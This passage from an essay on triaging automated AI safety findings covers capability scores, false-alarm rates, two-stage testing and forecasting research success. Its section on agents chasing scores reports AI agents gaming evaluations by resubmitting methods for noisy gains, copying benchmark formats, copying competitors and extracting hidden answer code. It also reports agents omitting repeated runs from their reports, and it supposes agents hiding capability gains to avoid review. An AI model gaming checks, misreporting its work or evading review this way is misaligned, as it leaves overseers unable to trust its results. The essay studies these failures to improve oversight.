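| MMLU falls by 20 points | reject | accept |
| Instruction following falls by 20 points | reject | reject |
| The model refuses many more harmless requests | reject only in experiments with a refusal gate | reject |
| MMLU and GSM8K both rise by 20 points | accept | accept |

### When the safety score is a capability score

A two-sided check is harder to design when the research goal is to improve performance on a task. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave AI agents the problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and the agents outperformed human researchers. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026) presents this work as research on scalable oversight. The weak model stands in for people who will one day have to supervise AI systems smarter than themselves.

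The usual score in this line of research is the share of a performance gap that the strong model recovers:

share recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The teacher's score is the weak model's accuracy on a task. The student's score is the strong model's accuracy after training on the teacher's answers, some of which are wrong. The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60%, the student scores 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 points between the teacher's score and the ceiling, or 75% of the gap.

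Once the teacher and the ceiling are fixed, the only way to raise this score is to make the strong model better at the task. A capability test on the same task would therefore flag every successful method. One way to learn more is to apply each new method to correct answers too, and see whether the ceiling moves. These results are invented, again with a teacher that scores 60%:

| Training method | Student trained on the teacher's answers | Same method with correct answers | Share recovered, original ceiling | Share recovered, new ceiling |
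|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 65% | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| A | 75% | 80% | 75% | 75% |
| B | 75% | 90% | 75% | 50% |

Methods A and B look equally good when measured against the original ceiling. But A only helps the student learn from a poor teacher, while B also improves training on correct answers, so any developer could use it immediately. Even A could have a commercial use, because developers often want to train models on tasks where they have few correct answers.

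## Whether such scores could guide triage

Triage means deciding which findings get scarce human review first, and which may pass without it. The evaluator in the August 2026 study gave every method three capability scores, so a lab could sort its methods by those scores. But a score only helps if it is available before the finding spreads, takes few resources to produce compared with the experiment, and ranks findings in roughly the right order. It also has to keep working when AI agents are trying to get past it.

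The deadline for triage can be very short. In the August study, each result and its code went to a forum shared by the whole team, so the other agents could build on it straight away. A lab that wants to stop its agents from building on a risky finding has minutes to decide, though it may have weeks if it only wants to decide what to publish.

### Minutes, days and years

Chen and colleagues report roughly 150 scored methods for each alignment failure, from runs of up to 48 hours, or about one method every 19 minutes. The times in this table for repeated runs and larger models are rough estimates because they depend on how many chips a lab has.

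| Measure | What has to happen first | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Three short capability tests | half an hour of training | minutes |
| Thousands of questions, with repeated runs and controls | several more training runs | hours |
| The same method on a much larger model | a long training run | days |
| Expert rating | someone reads the method closely | hours or days |
| Citations | other people write papers | months for the first, years for a useful count |
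| Adoption in released models | a developer builds and sells a product | often years |

Only the short tests can score methods as fast as the agents produce them without much extra computing. An expert can rate one finding in an afternoon, but a reviewer who spent just one hour on each of the study's 1,601 methods would need 40 working weeks. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, while an agent's use of Claude cost about $4 an hour. Each method took an agent about 1.6 hours, so an hour of human review would cost as much as producing about 23 more methods, excluding the cost of the chips.

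Unfortunately, the slow measures come closest to measuring downstream spillover, the progress that other people make by using a finding. They could still be useful for checking the fast ones. In a few years, someone could look up which 2026 findings developers had adopted, and whether those findings had unusually high capability scores at the time. That will only be possible if labs keep the scores.

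### What a fairly good test would flag

Suppose 20 out of 1,000 findings raise capability enough to matter, and a test catches 80% of these but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. It flags 65 findings, of which 16 matter and 49 are false alarms, and it misses 4 that matter. About three quarters of the flags are wrong, but the test still greatly helps someone with time to review only 65 findings, because 65 picked at random would include only 1.3 that matter, on average.

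How much a flag means depends heavily on the base rate, the share of findings that matter in the first place:

share of flags that are real = b × s / (b × s + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the base rate, s is the share of important findings that the test catches, and f is the share of harmless ones that it flags. With the same test (s = 80%, f = 5%), the results are:

| Findings that matter, out of 1,000 | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
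|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 45 | 64% |
| 20 | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 2 | 1.6 | 49.9 | 3% |

A large batch also produces false alarms even when every method in it is harmless. If each of the three capability tests has a 2.5% chance of flagging a harmless method for a gain, 1,601 harmless methods would produce about 120 false alarms on average across 4,803 test results. If the three tests are independent, these alarms would fall on about 117 different methods.

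Sorting methods by score has the same problem as setting a threshold. On a test with 200 questions, where a fifth of the answers flip between right and wrong, the luckiest of 1,601 harmless methods would seem to gain 10 or 11 points. A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but make real gains harder to detect. To expect only one false alarm in the batch, the lab would have to ignore any gain below about 3.5 standard errors, which would raise the smallest gain it could reliably detect on that test from about 9 points to 14.

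A better solution is to test the flagged methods again, with a new training run and new questions. If the second test also has a 2.5% false alarm rate, only about 3 of the 120 false alarms should remain. Retraining 117 methods for half an hour each takes about 59 hours on one chip, compared with roughly 800 hours for the original 1,601.

A second test can't recover anything the first one missed, though, so the first should be fairly loose. In the earlier example with 20 important findings, suppose the loose version of the first test catches 95% of them and flags 20% of the harmless ones, while the second test catches 90% of the important findings and flags 5% of the harmless ones.

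| | First test alone | Strict first test, then second | Loose first test, then second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Findings tested twice | 0 | 65 | 215 |
| Final flags | 65 | 17 | 27 |
| Real ones among them | 16 | 14 | 17 |
| Important findings missed | 4 | 6 | 3 |

With the loose first test, the lab has fewer false alarms and misses than with one test alone, but it has to run 215 extra tests. These figures depend on the two tests making unrelated mistakes. If neither test covers software or planning, for example, both will miss a method that improves only those skills.

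### How often automated research finds anything big

Nobody knows the real base rate for automated safety research, because nobody has published the capability gains of a large batch of methods. Some evidence comes from agents that were trying to improve capabilities. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI of whether models can invent a training method as good as one people had recently published.

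The human method was SDPO, from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026). In ordinary reinforcement learning for maths and code, a model gets a single number for each attempt, which carries little information about where it went wrong. SDPO also uses written feedback such as error messages and turns it into a much more detailed training signal, without a stronger model as a teacher.

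Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 3,000 chip-hours each, enough for 6,000 of the August study's half-hour training runs. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or could use the internet. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it also made training slower. At equal training time it achieved 15%, apparently by copying older methods that Sol already knew. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper during training, still fell short of its results.

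Prime Intellect, an AI company, ran several models as autonomous researchers without internet access and also found nothing fundamentally new. The ingredients of the best solutions all resembled published ones. According to AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, agents have made progress mainly on tasks where success is easy to verify.

If agents that are trying to advance capabilities rarely find anything big, agents working on safety should do so by accident even less often. On this evidence, 20 in 1,000 is probably too high for large gains, and most flags would be false alarms. But two attempts at one task can't establish a rate. Owen and Bye also say that progress has been exceptionally fast, so a base rate measured with one generation of models may be wrong for the next.

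Small gains are much more common. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* (2026) discusses the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. According to the contest's records, AI systems helped with four recent improvements. People found deeper ones, such as Muon, a training algorithm that cut the time by 21%. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did the post-training from a fairly vague prompt, which suggests agents can do a lot of capabilities work without inventing anything.

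Such scores would be hard to use for triage, because many small gains add up but each is too small for any practical test to detect. Measuring the average gain across a whole batch of methods would be much easier. A lab could use that average to tell whether its automated safety research was raising capabilities overall, but not to decide which methods to hold back.

A low base rate also makes it hard to measure a test's accuracy. A lab may wait a long time for 20 real cases, and if the test catches 16 of them, its true catch rate could still be anywhere from about 58% to 92%. The lab could instead disguise methods known to raise capability as safety methods and count how many the test flags.

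### Predicting results before anyone runs the experiment

A forecast could be made even earlier than a capability test, because it needs only a description of the method. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, tried to predict which of two research ideas would do better on a set of benchmarks. They took the ideas and results from conference papers, trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs, and let it search earlier papers. On 1,585 newer pairs, it picked the better-performing idea 77% of the time.

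People found this surprisingly hard. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs about language models, spending about nine minutes per pair, and their majority vote was right on 22 (48.9%). The trained model was right on 29 (64.4%). With only 45 pairs, the size of its lead is very uncertain.

The most relevant test used unpublished ideas for prompting methods, half of them written by an AI agent. Human researchers had spent an average of 103 hours carrying out each idea. The model was right on 21 of 33 pairs (63.6%), and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve.

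Wen and colleagues also report that models without the special training did no better than chance, which slightly understates those models' performance. The team asked about every pair in both orders and counted an answer as wrong if the two predictions disagreed. A model that guessed at random each time would therefore be right on only about 25% of pairs, while GPT-4.1 without that training was right on about 52%.

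The 77% figure resembles the AUROC of an anomaly detector, which also measures how often a pair is ranked correctly. If the forecaster's scores for important and harmless findings followed two bell curves of equal width, triage at an AUROC of 77% would catch only about 5 of the 20 important findings with a 5% false alarm rate. At an AUROC of 64% it would catch 2 or 3, and picking at random would catch 1. Catching 16 would take an AUROC of about 96%.

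Later work has improved the method more than it has tested its value for triage. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) found that specially trained small models could match or beat leading models at comparing ideas. It used results from public leaderboards for language tasks and did not test how well the forecasts work for shortlisting.

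*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) comes closer. It covers more than 2,600 experiments in nine research settings, which used over 171,000 chip-hours, or about 66 each. Giving a model the lessons from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between its predictions and the actual results by 0.27. When agents could run only a fixed number of experiments, these lessons raised the best gain they found by 15.8%. Forecasts are more useful here than in the August study, where running the experiment takes only half an hour.

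None of these forecasters predicts whether a safety method will raise general capability. The August study would be a natural source of training data, because it produced a short paper and capability scores for each method. But most of the gains were probably too small for the tests to measure, so a forecaster trained on those scores would learn a lot of noise.

Findings that don't involve training a model are even harder to score. Wen and colleagues excluded papers about "rethinking" and "understanding" because such papers don't compare two methods on a benchmark. Much interpretability research falls into this category. A forecaster could instead be trained on old papers to predict whether developers will use a finding within five years. But today's models have already been trained on text that reveals what became of those papers, so a fair test would require new papers and a five-year wait.

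### Agents that chase the score

Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating on 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%. In 26 of these cases, the agent resubmitted the same method to get a higher score from noise. Others copied the format of the benchmarks into their training data or tried to mislead the reviewer. Of these forms of cheating, only resubmission got a method into the top three of its leaderboard.

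Sol and Fable 5 both repeated runs in Epoch AI's test. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Researchers therefore had to check every result by hand, which is work that triage is supposed to save.

Another alignment team described three automated projects in August 2026, each with four to six Claude agents and a shared leaderboard. In one, the agents wrote a blog post arguing an assigned position, and another AI graded it. After about 150 submissions the post had hardly changed, because the agents had worked out that the grades were noisy and kept resubmitting it in the hope of a higher one. When the researchers asked them to do good science instead, they kept trying to raise the score.

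In another project, the agents had to plant a hidden behaviour in a model so that later training wouldn't remove it. They reached the top score almost immediately, then invented harder tests of their own and found a method that worked. The researchers considered this by far the most successful of the three projects, and thought it went well because the agents no longer had a score to improve. But the agents' descriptions of their work became so strange that people had trouble checking the work.

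The remaining project, on teaching a model invented concepts, seemed to go well until the researchers paused individual agents and questioned them. They then learned that one had copied a competitor and another had submitted more than ten near-identical versions in a row.

Agents could get past a capability check the same way, by resubmitting a method until it passes. Suppose a method raises capability by an amount that the check detects 80% of the time. If the noise in each run is independent, the method has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three tries and an 89% chance in ten. A lab can prevent this by averaging all the runs of a method instead of accepting the best one.

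Agents currently have no reason to hide capability gains, because nothing happens if they produce one. They would have a reason if a high score sent a method to slow human review. An agent could then lower the score without removing the ability, for example by training the model to decline hard maths problems. The simplest precaution is not to show agents the triage score or reward them for it. This may not be enough, because an agent that knows the tests exist can guess what they measure.

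Outside evaluators also have trouble with agents that exploit tests. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks, the model's measured ability depended heavily on how METR counted its cheating attempts, such as extracting hidden source code that described the expected answer. Discarding every such run might underestimate the model's ability, while accepting them all would overestimate it.

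Some measures make the findings easier to read. In the August study, a second AI compared each method's description with its code and rejected it if they didn't match. A reader of the three case studies suggested a stricter measure, in which the agent would submit only written instructions and a separate agent would carry them out and receive the score. Instructions too obscure to follow would then score badly.

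### Errors that reviewers don't notice

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that automated safety research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe even if no agent sabotages the research. They worry about fuzzy tasks, which have no clear standard of success, especially those where human judgement is systematically wrong. Training agents on human approval of such work will tend to leave the mistakes that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, and they produce so much work that reviewers may feel pressure to hurry.

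Bowkis and colleagues discuss judgements of whether an AI is safe, but predicting what a finding will enable is a similar task, as the dispute over human feedback shows. Capability tests give clear results, but what they measure is easier to determine than what a finding will enable.

They also warn that findings from copies of one model are likely to share errors. In the 1,000-finding example, all 4 misses might therefore use one technique whose effects the test doesn't measure, and the next thousand findings could include many more such misses.

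Letting an AI agent pick the most important findings could save reviewers' time, but Bowkis and colleagues point out, in discussing safety assessments, that people then have to trust the agent's judgement of what is important. They suggest having an agent condense a large body of research into a few new results, and scoring these by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. That would test whether the new results left anything out, but not whether the original conclusions were right.

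### A rough score or none

The best argument for a rough score is that labs already do triage without one. Chen and colleagues chose which methods to test further mainly by their safety scores, so a method that raised capability but ranked fortieth on the leaderboard would probably get no attention. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies track the gap between how much oversight their research needs and how much it gets. If reviewers can read only 65 of 1,000 findings, a score that leads them to 16 of the important ones is much better than a method that leads them to one or two, and even a forecaster that finds 5 would be an improvement. The tests the evaluator has already run provide most of the information needed.

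People may wrongly assume that all 935 unflagged findings are safe. RLHF would probably have been among them, because it lowered capability scores on ordinary tests. Findings that don't involve training a model would have no score, which readers of a long table could easily mistake for a low score.

Checking a few unflagged findings would give little reassurance. If a reviewer checked 100 of the 935 at random and found nothing important, as many as 26 important findings could still remain at 95% confidence, which is more than the 20 in the whole example. Showing that fewer than five remained would take about 420 reviews, again with nothing important found. Reviewers could therefore use a score of this quality to decide what to read first, but not what to skip.

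Reviewers may also be able to skip some reading because the agents often use the same approaches. In the August study, 98% of the methods against sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those against power seeking trained it to prefer some answers to others. A reviewer could read a few examples of each common approach closely and spend the rest of their time on the methods that did something else.
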